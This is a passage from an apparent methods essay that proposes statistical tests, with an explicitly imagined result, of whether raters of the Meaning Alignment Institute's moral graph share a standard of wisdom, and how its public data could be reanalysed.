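### An imagined result

Suppose researchers run these tests with seven parenting cards. In the two-way test, the more popular story in each pair gets 74% yes votes on average, and its reverse gets 36%. Choosing the more popular story after the votes are counted would create a gap of about ten points even if raters had no preference, but this gap is 38 points. The average yes rate is 55%, so raters lean only slightly towards agreeing. Two of the 35 groups of three are circular, and coin flips would produce two or fewer only 1.7% of the time.

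When the researchers remove the stories, the two "wiser" groups agree with each other on 19 of the 21 pairs, and both agree with the story version on 18. The stories therefore did not create the order. The same order appears in a second context, so narrow contexts were probably not hiding disagreement about these cards.

The "more general" ranking agrees with the "wiser" ranking on 12 pairs, close to the 10.5 we would expect from unrelated rankings. The "more popular" ranking agrees with it on 14. But the "kinder" ranking agrees with it on 19, the same number of pairs that the two "wiser" groups agree on.

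These results would be strong evidence that the raters share a standard and would nearly rule out generality. They would not show that the standard is wisdom, because the "wiser" and "kinder" groups gave equally similar answers. The researchers would next need pairs of cards on which the two qualities conflict, such as one about firmness that serves a child's long-term needs and one about gentleness that neglects them. Ten such pairs, with 30 votes on each of the two questions, would take 600 votes from 200 people. If raters called the firm cards wiser and the gentle cards kinder, the case for a shared idea of wisdom would be much stronger.

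If instead both stories had won in 18 of the 21 pairs, and the two groups without stories had agreed on only 11 pairs, the order in the 2023 graph would probably have come from GPT-4's choice of directions and the raters' readiness to accept them.

### What the existing data could show

Some of this work needs no new raters. How much researchers could do depends on how detailed the Meaning Alignment Institute's public files are:

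| Data in the files | Possible reanalysis |
|---|---|
| Links, cards and contexts | Simulate coin-flip directions, count cycles within and across contexts, and check whether longer cards win |
| Vote totals, including rejected pairs | Restore disputed links, look for near-cycles, and find any pairs with stories in both directions |
| All proposed moves | Count the cycles that GPT-4 proposed and the raters removed |
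| Individual votes | Find raters who judged all three sides of a triangle, and compare political groups |

Researchers could use the list of proposed moves to build a fairer baseline than coin flips. They would keep GPT-4's directions and approve as many proposals as the raters did, but at random, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real graph had fewer cycles than nearly all of these random graphs, the raters must have removed cycles by more than luck.

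This may not settle much, however. Suppose GPT-4 proposed 150 moves that contained ten separate cycles of three, and raters approved 100 of the moves. If they had chosen the moves at random, about three of the cycles would remain on average, but one or none would remain about 16% of the time.

Researchers could draw separate graphs for Republicans and Democrats and count the links that run in opposite directions. The individual votes needed for this probably exist, because the institute used them to look for agreement between the parties. Each link has at most 15 votes on average, which leaves only about seven per party, so some links would differ by chance. Researchers could estimate how many by shuffling the party labels among participants and redrawing the graphs many times.
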